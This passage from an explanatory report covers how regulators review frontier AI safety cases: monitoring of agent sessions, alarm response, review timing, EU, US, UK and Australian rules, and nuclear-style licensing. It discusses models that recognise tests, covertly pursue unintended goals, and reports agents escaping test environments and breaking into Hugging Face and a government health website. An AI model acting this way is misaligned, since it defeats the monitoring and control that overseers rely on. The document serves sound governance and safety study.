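# How regulators review AI developers' safety cases: timing, staff access and independence

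## Safety cases and the two ways to review them

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail and petrochemicals have written them for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The older practice was to show that a design followed set rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that rules gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of a whole system.

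By 2024 the idea had reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of it into their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called the full safety case an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet argue for the safety of AI models as rigorously as engineers do for aircraft or reactors. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess their models' risks in a similar way but do not always concern one decision or threshold.

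A reviewer can wait for the finished safety case, or can read drafts and question the developer's staff while they are still writing it. The choice affects what the reviewer can check, whether the review ends before the decision it should inform, and how independent of the company the reviewer remains.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objective defines "safe enough"; in their sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model, with which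 safeguards and for how long. The evidence includes test results, expert judgements and records of procedures. The argument connects the evidence to the objective, and test results without an argument are not a safety case. Readers assume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

The argument is structured as a tree, with one claim at the top and sub-claims below it that, if all true, make the top claim true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two sub-claims are that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards removed, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer keeps dividing claims until each is narrow enough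 to check directly against evidence.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, breaks a step of the argument. Suppose a company cites a successful drill of its emergency protocol. Evidence that staff might ignore the protocol in a real emergency is a defeater, because the drill's result no longer supports the claim about real use. The developer can answer a defeater by changing the system or the argument. Any remaining doubt should appear in the case as a residual risk, with a reason for accepting it.

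### An invented example: Model X

Suppose a developer wants its own employees to use a new model, Model X, before any public release. This is internal deployment. The developer claims that internal use of Model X is acceptably safe because:

1. tests show that it cannot do a named dangerous task;
2. a monitor reads every agent session, that is, every stretch of work in which the model acts on its own with software tools;
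3. staff act on alarms within an hour;
4. the model behaves the same when it is not being tested.

The safety case needs all four claims. Test results are evidence about the named task in daily use only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. For everything else that Model X might do wrong, the developer relies on the monitor, which is of little use if nobody answers the alarm. Each claim has obvious defeaters. The testers may have worked without tools that employees will give the model. The model may recognise when it is being tested. One research team may run its agents on a system that the monitor does not cover. The alarm log may show long waits for a response at weekends.

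Confidence in an argument of this shape is also lower than confidence in its parts. If a reader had 95% confidence in each of the four claims, and the claims were independent, confidence in the top claim would be 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did the reverse calculation for a small, seven-component fragment of their cyber case and found that a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. They note that the figures could improve where a developer has several different arguments for the same claim. Even so, one weak claim in the Model X case is a problem for the whole case.

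The claims about monitoring, alarms and behaviour in tests have real counterparts at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The company expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its training guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning and not deployment, recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A reviewer would want to check these statements because they are OpenAI's own account of its rules and practice.

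### Why the developer's own case needs an outside reader

The people who know Model X best also want to use it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the writers set out to show that the system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. Even honest writers can then fall into confirmation bias, seeking and interpreting evidence to fit what they already believe. For example, a team that expects its model to fail at a dangerous task may pick a test that is unlikely to reveal the ability. A developer under commercial pressure also has an incentive to conclude that its model is safe, since it loses time and money if its own case fails. Feakins and colleagues use the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for the result, a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion the company had already reached.

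External reviewers do find problems. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A person involved said the evaluators found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides an AI example. It examined an argument Google DeepMind had already published that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do such harm. The reviewers responded with the example of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Nobody had hidden anything; the update went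 out through a privileged route and the ordinary controls failed. The outage undercuts the premise as DeepMind worded it, although it was an accident and so does not show that Gemini could have done anything similar on purpose.

Outside readers also have biases. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the partisanship of defence and prosecution roughly cancels out. The comparison is a good one, but a trial also has a judge to weigh the two sides' arguments.

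### The two timelines

Sequential review starts when the developer submits a finished safety case and ends when the reviewer records a judgement. In collaborative review, the reviewer reads drafts, questions the developer's staff and comments before the case is final.

| Stage | Sequential review | Collaborative review |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and first draft | The developer works alone. | The reviewer sees the case for the first time and comments on the claims. |
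| Testing and gathering evidence | The developer chooses and runs the tests. | The reviewer questions the staff who run the tests and answer the alarms, and can suggest further tests. |
| Final text | The developer submits it. The reviewer sees the case for the first time. | The developer submits a text whose earlier versions the reviewer knows. |
| Questions after submission | The reviewer questions the people who answer for the submission. | The reviewer checks what the developer did with earlier comments. |
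| Judgement | The reviewer records whether the argument holds. | The reviewer records whether the argument holds. |
| Decision | The decision-maker allows internal use, refuses it or sends the case back. | The decision-maker allows internal use, refuses it or sends the case back. |

The two methods differ in whether the reviewer can influence the text of the safety case, and the tests behind it, before the developer commits to them. A reviewer who rejects a finished case and later receives a new version is still working sequentially, however many rounds this takes, because the developer settled each version alone.

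The DeepMind review was mostly sequential. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They received a clarification of the top claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on their draft near the end. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that with more frequent feedback between them and DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. Nuclear licensing is an example of collaborative review. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues, nuclear regulators commonly take part throughout, giving guidance and feedback on early drafts.

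Collaborative review also depends on when the developer starts writing. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should grow with the system from the start of development until retirement, and they criticise much of the AI literature for treating it as a justification that the developer assembles at deployment. If the Model X team writes its whole case in the last two weeks before launch, reviewers have no early drafts to read, and the two timelines are nearly the same.

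### Adviser, reviewer and decision-maker

An adviser helps the developer improve the case, and the developer may ignore the advice. A reviewer judges whether the case is sound. The decision-maker decides whether the model may be used and is accountable for the consequences. In the Model X example, an adviser might suggest that the developer test its alarms at weekends. A reviewer would judge whether the one-hour claim is justified, and a decision-maker could permit internal use on weekdays only.

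In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues use a simple diagram to separate the roles. A writer sends the case to a red team, which attacks it and then either returns it with feedback or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. In practice one body often holds two roles. Buhl, Sett and colleagues note that a regulator may be both reviewer and decision-maker. Collaborative review can also make the reviewer an adviser. Whoever proposed the weekend test later has to judge whether the resulting claim is good enough, which is one of several ways a reviewer can lose independence.

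OpenAI's guidelines say that several of the developer's senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, each with a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The veto gives these reviewers real power, but they all work for the developer, so the arrangement addresses none of the concerns about incentives that make people want an outside reviewer.

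Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a safety case informed a decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not establish whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it as exploratory research. Reviewing such a safety case can improve its argument without affecting what the company does.

### Regulators, external reviewers and what a review needs

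A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the developer. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a company to build or operate. An external reviewer is any person or body outside the developer that judges the case. This includes regulators, but many external reviewers have no legal power and work by agreement or from published documents. A public body can be an external reviewer without being a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that AISI should be an independent technical body and not become a regulator.

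Any reviewer of Model X can ask for the alarm log, but only a regulator with the right powers can require the developer to provide it. Which authorities have such powers over AI developers depends on current law. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had to fill gaps of this kind themselves. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so they adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also wrote their own analysis of how harm might occur, because DeepMind had not published one.

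A good reviewer would need more than legal power. Buhl, Sett and colleagues write that a review body would ideally have expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, enough staff time for in-depth review, powers to gather information, and access to the model. With access, a reviewer could repeat some of the Model X tests rather than take the developer's scores on trust. The body also needs secure storage, because safety cases contain trade secrets and sensitive details, and checks on its own work, such as an appeals process or regular audits. Expertise may be the hardest of these to get, because a public body may have to pay well above its usual salaries to attract people from industry.

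Outside specialists could fill some of the gaps. They could supply evidence for the case, advise the reviewer on a single question, or review the whole document. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also mention a risk case, in which a separate team argues that the system is not safe enough. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities in established industries, including the British Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea began as a way to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

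Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggest setting up provisional bodies before a fully equipped reviewer exists. These bodies would at first mainly give advice and feedback, then take on the power to decide once they have had practice. The researchers warn that, until then, decision-makers should be wary of relying too heavily on safety cases.

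## Which authorities can review AI safety cases today

No authority in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States has to approve a frontier AI safety case before a developer releases a model. The European Commission comes closest. Developers send it a document that resembles a safety case, and it can test a model or remove it from the European market. Some US states collect safety documents and can fine companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models only when developers agree. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

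| Reviewer | What it receives, and when | Questions and tests | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | A report with the developer's safety argument, by market launch | Can demand information and test the model | Can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | No power to test | None; the state can fine |
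| New York's DIGIT office, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | A state research centre will evaluate systems | None; the state can fine |
| Private auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Evidence of compliance, once a year | Part of the audit | None through the audit |
| US federal government | No fixed document | Voluntary tests | No licensing power, but it has used export controls |
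| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share | By agreement | None |

### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), these duties apply to any frontier company that has used at least 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies.

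Under that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, with the safety margin the developer used;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the developer decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
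- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each.

This is effectively a safety case, although it isn't called one. Under the second item, developers list some of their own defeaters in advance. The developer of Model X, the invented model in the previous section, might write that its justification fails if employees connect the model to tools that the monitor does not cover. The AI Office receives the full text, except for redactions required by national security law, and the public receives at most a summary. The office can also ask for more test samples.

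The deadline is the weak point because developers only have to give the AI Office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market, so officials may start reading on launch day. A developer that promptly sends an interim report containing the justification can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and unlike in sequential review, it does so before the reviewer makes any judgement. An official who then finds a flaw in the argument has to act against a model that customers already use.

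Similar rules apply to later versions. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the original justification, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to send the AI Office the updated report. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

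Internal deployment fits this scheme poorly. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or oversee other models. But the deadline depends on market launch, so employees could use Model X for months before the AI Office received a report on it. It is also unclear how far the Act applies before launch. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* (2026) describes a dispute over this after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. Some experts think the Act does not apply to such tests, because it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. In a Commission official's view, it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

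### Informal contact before launch

The AI Office can learn about a model well before it receives the report. Developers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects developers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office would work closely with companies in the first year of the rules, especially those that had signed the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

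This contact could become collaborative review if officials read draft reports and commented on the tests behind them, but nothing requires either side to do so. The Code's commitment on Model Reports has no stage at which the AI Office sees a draft. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may choose to start a "structured dialogue" about a developer's internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to a model. The guidelines warn, in a passage that Kodama and Chen quote, that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and model access throughout a model's life.

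### What the Commission can do after it reads the report

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It would normally start by asking the developer for documents and further information. The AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the AI Act's panel of independent scientists. Finally, the Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring or misleading the AI Office, or for obstructing an evaluation.

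The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests officials run. With this access, a reviewer of Model X could look for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

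The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must first consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert under the regulation. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not qualify.

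Questioning staff is harder. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises that cover AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not the models underneath them. The AI Office supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, so on this reading officials could interview OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT. They would have to rely on written requests and voluntary dialogue for questions about the underlying model alone, and a claim such as "staff act on alarms within an hour" is difficult to check that way.

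The Commission can stop a release quickly by ordering interim measures that keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A poor safety argument might meet that test, but the Commission would have to know about it in time, and the report's deadline does little to ensure that.

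So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes such requests as legally binding, while Mätzler dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a false answer. For models, Mondaq lists fines for ignoring a request, so a developer that didn't answer would risk a fine even if the request was titled "simple".

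The Commission's public warnings have been stronger. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In early November the AI Office was still analysing the first replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

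### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their models from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

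A framework describes a company's general method and does not have to argue that a particular model is safe, but a company that breaks a promise in its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For example, if the developer of Model X promises in its framework to answer alarms within an hour, the state can fine it for taking longer, but a slow response does not breach a framework that lacks this promise. The maximum fine is also small for these companies, at no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of the large developers.

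The quarterly summaries are more unusual because they cover internal deployment. California might learn about the risks of Model X while only employees were using it, long before the AI Office received a Model Report. But it would receive only the developer's summary, without the evidence a reviewer would need to test the conclusion, and SB 53 does not let the state office inspect the model or halt its use. Kodama and Chen explain that the law also protects California staff who work on risk assessment if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general. This helps when someone inside already believes the safety case is wrong, but it does not let a reviewer question the engineers who wrote it.

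In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a first step. They argue that the state should let companies design their own safety practices, since companies hold much of the expertise, but that it should make them disclose the evidence and should develop the means to verify it. They add that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Michael Chen, AI science adviser at the Office that receives the summaries, also seems to want more scrutiny. After OpenAI and the research organisation METR published reports on the Hugging Face incident, he called for a "third-party deep dive" into the findings about how the models had misbehaved, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

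New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee large developers, which must register with the state. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review their safety frameworks and will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The centre's value as a reviewer will depend on whether developers give it access to unreleased models, since a published framework contains little of the evidence that a safety case needs.

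Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor, a private firm or organisation hired by the developer, will check compliance with the law rather than judge whether the safety argument for a particular model holds. Audits are not tied to model releases, so a company that launched a model in February could receive its audit in December, after releasing a successor. An annual audit can still uncover problems that recur across models, such as a monitoring team that routinely answers alarms late.

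### The US federal government and Claude Fable 5

Congress has not created a federal reviewer. Members of both parties have proposed mandatory audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none of these had become law by November 2026 (Tam, *United States*). The federal government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works by agreement with developers. In July the White House was close to completing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear how the review would work, how a frontier model would be defined and whether the framework was really voluntary.

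Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5, as described by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains the last doubt. A presidential order had set up voluntary evaluations and stated that it should not be read as a licensing scheme. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later, after private talks with the White House, with new safeguards that limited its abilities and passed requests to weaker models more often.

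Cato mainly objects that nobody outside the talks could tell why Fable had been too dangerous to release, or why it was later safe enough. Anthropic said officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation. Cato concludes that the process was "untraceable, and essentially undisputable", and in that respect worse than formal licensing, under which an agency must give reasons that a company can challenge on appeal.

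Cato opposes licensing in general, so it had a motive to present the episode as a warning, and its account of the earlier tests relies on Anthropic's word. The objection about records is still a good one. If a reviewer records which claim failed, the developer knows what to fix and others can check whether the fix worked. In the Fable case, the government had the power to take a model off the market, but there was no public safety case and no recorded judgement on one. The EU, by contrast, had detailed documents and a formal procedure, but the procedure had not yet led the Commission to remove a model.

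The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, relies on auditors hired by the companies. After meeting with the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also agreed to publish a timeline for technical controls that monitor how their models behave in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the statement but mentions no government body that would receive the auditors' findings and no consequence for a company whose auditor found a serious fault.

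### The United Kingdom, and Australia's plans

AISI probably knows more about safety cases than any other public body, but it has the least power of the bodies discussed here. In its 2024 research programme, it set out to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, working with two frontier developers and several research groups. It also planned to evaluate the sketches informally and have red teams attack them. This is fully collaborative review, but the sketches were research exercises, and a developer could ignore the criticism or keep a real safety case to itself.

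The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the consequences in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges AISI's expertise but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, and it does not settle what happens when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, verify safety claims independently and halt deployment. It also found that developers are not required to provide evidence of safety before release, and that there is too little control over internal deployment.

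The committee can recommend new laws but cannot make them. Meanwhile, developers have continued to offer voluntary commitments. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed ten principles for responsible development drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 2026).

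Australia plans to go further. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for a dedicated frontier AI regulator, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, or face "significant penalties". The same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft legislation yet and that the government has not said when the rules would start or which models they would cover.

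## The case for reviewing a finished submission

A country that creates a frontier AI regulator, as Australia plans to, has to decide when that regulator will first read a developer's safety case. The regulator could wait until the safety case is finished. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) largely does this. A company writes and checks its own safety case, then submits it, and at important stages cannot go ahead until ONR agrees. The argument for doing the same with AI has five premises, some much stronger than others.

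### Why a reviewer might wait

A reviewer needs a text that has stopped changing. Suppose the safety case for Model X, the invented example, says that staff answer alarms within an hour, and the developer changes this to two hours after reading the weekend logs. A reviewer who has commented on several drafts could approve an argument that no longer fits the system. Something similar has happened with reactors. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, said that some designs were immature when ONR assessed them, and that companies later built something that did not quite match what ONR had accepted. AI developers update their models continually, and test results for one version may not hold for the next, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming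 Inability Safety Case*. A fixed text is therefore useful only if it names the version it covers and the developer submits a new text when the model changes.

The developer also has to remain responsible for the argument. ONR expects safety cases to be "right first time". Its guide for inspectors, *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), says that a serious fault in a submission points to a problem in how the company produces safety cases, and that the company should fix both. A fault is evidence of such a problem only if the company finished the text by itself. If an inspector has already pointed out the faults in three drafts, a clean final version is weak evidence that the company can find such faults alone. This is the strongest reason for reviewing a finished submission in the case of AI, because a developer changes its models too often for any regulator to check every change.

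Equal treatment is a weaker reason. If every developer submits a finished case and the regulator judges all of them by published criteria, a company that has had fifty meetings with officials should face the same test as one that has had two. ONR publishes its criteria in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend published guidelines for AI on what counts as enough evidence, with precise standards wherever possible. Their example of a precise standard comes from aviation, where a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within ten nautical miles at a specified reliability.

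Published criteria don't guarantee consistent judgements, though. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, which draws on a June 2026 meeting of about 30 senior practitioners from hazardous industries and their regulators, reports that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation at different times. British nuclear law sets goals and leaves companies to decide how to meet them, so inspectors have to use a lot of judgement. AI has far fewer settled standards than nuclear power, so its inspectors would probably disagree more.

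A reviewer who waits for the finished submission has no part in writing the case. If the reviewer had suggested a claim, rejecting it later would mean admitting that the suggestion was poor. ONR expects the same independence inside companies, where people who had no role in producing a safety case should review it. Waiting also lets reviewers think about the risks before they see how the developer has framed them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own analysis first for this reason, but that is hard after months of reading drafts.

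Finally, a regulator can explain a judgement on a fixed text by pointing to the claims that failed, and the company can answer or appeal. When the company behind the planned Sizewell C power station applied for a licence, ONR produced separate assessment reports on civil engineering, external hazards, organisational capability and other subjects. The secret talks over Claude Fable 5 produced nothing comparable. But the right to challenge a regulator may be of limited use. Attendees at the Hazards Forum session heard that operators who ask for clarity are sometimes told that only a court can settle the point. Operators have little incentive to go to court, because they alone bear the consequences if they are wrong. An AI developer with a launch date next month would probably give in as well, but it could still use the written reasons to see what to fix.

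### How ONR assesses a safety case

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate certain kinds of nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The standard licence has 36 conditions. One requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and another requires a sound process for producing them.

1. The company agrees a schedule of submissions with ONR. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) ties these to stages in a plant's life: design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. An early safety case consists mostly of principles and intentions, while one for an operating plant needs much more evidence.
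2. The company plans its argument, writes it and verifies it. Qualified people who did not write it then assess it, and it goes to the company's Nuclear Safety Committee, which includes independent members. ONR regards it as a bad sign if a company relies on these last two checks to catch most of the faults.
3. The company submits the case to ONR, having left enough time in its programme for the assessment.
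4. ONR's specialists judge the submission against the published principles. ONR's guidance on assessment also covers how the actual condition of the plant compares with the claims in the documents.
5. Inspectors record what they found. For a new site, ONR staff write a report that recommends whether the Chief Nuclear Inspector should grant a licence.
6. ONR gives or withholds permission for the next stage.

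ONR enforces the last step with hold points. It can use its licence powers to tell a company to stop at a given point until ONR issues a formal consent. Inspectors must justify how they use such permissions, according to the RPC's *Revised Guidance on Flexible Permissioning* (2017), an opinion from a British government advisory committee. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has similar powers over other hazardous industries. Some activities can start or continue only with HSE's consent, a licence or HSE's acceptance of a safety case, according to its *Permissioning and licensing*.

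Hold points make sequential review more practical. A nuclear company submits a finished safety case for each important stage, rather than one enormous document for the whole project, and can often test a plant with harmless materials before it asks to bring in radioactive ones. The developer of Model X might need one consent before any employee used the model, another before the model could change the company's own code, and a third before public release. Each safety case would be short enough to finish, and the regulator could stop the project before the riskiest step.

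When inspectors examine how a company produces safety cases, ONR also tells them to meet the people who wrote the case, those who verified it and the independent reviewers. Inspectors should ask whether staff feel free to raise doubts and whether managers are willing to delay a project when a safety case runs into trouble, and they should ask for examples. A reviewer who waits for the finished text can therefore still question the people behind it, but does so after the company has committed itself to an answer.

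### What early talks may settle

ONR speaks to companies long before they submit a safety case for a particular plant. In the Generic Design Assessment, which ONR developed with the Environment Agency, a reactor company brings its design to the regulators before it starts expensive construction, and they look for anything that would prevent the plant from being built in Britain. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* describes the process as voluntary. Finnerty told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that some submissions to it had been inadequate. He said early meetings help companies understand what ONR requires, so their submissions are stronger.

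ONR also attaches inspectors to particular sites, where they spend several weeks a year with the operator. It offers companies a "sandbox", a safe space to test new ideas, because some had been reluctant to mention an idea in case ONR rejected it and held it against them. At Sellafield, a nuclear site with ageing ponds and silos full of waste, ONR worked with the operator, the Environment Agency and government bodies to speed up the clean-up. Without action, the danger there would have grown every year. Finnerty insisted that none of this compromised ONR's independence in making decisions, which he called a "red line". This is ONR's own account, but it shows that a regulator can review finished submissions and still talk to companies beforehand.

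The main disagreement is over what the regulator and developer may settle in those talks. A defender of sequential review can accept that the regulator explains its criteria, agrees a timetable and says what evidence it will need. In March, the regulator might ask the developer of Model X for alarm logs that include weekends. It should not say that an hour is a fast enough response, because it will have to judge that claim in June. If it has already accepted the claim, its formal review of it will be mostly a formality.

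It is hard to separate early advice from judgement, because an official who says that a design has no obvious problems has already made part of the judgement. ONR deals with this by making some early judgements formal. In a Generic Design Assessment, the company submits documents, and ONR assesses them and issues a certificate if the design is successful. The review is early but still sequential, since ONR judges what the company has submitted and records the result. An AI regulator could treat a developer's plan for testing a model in the same way, approving or rejecting it before the tests begin.

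### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published the fullest example of this kind of review in AI. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with Google DeepMind. METR's reviewers had closer contact with Anthropic when they examined its risk reports.

DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) had two parts:

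1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developer monitors it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly in tests of both.

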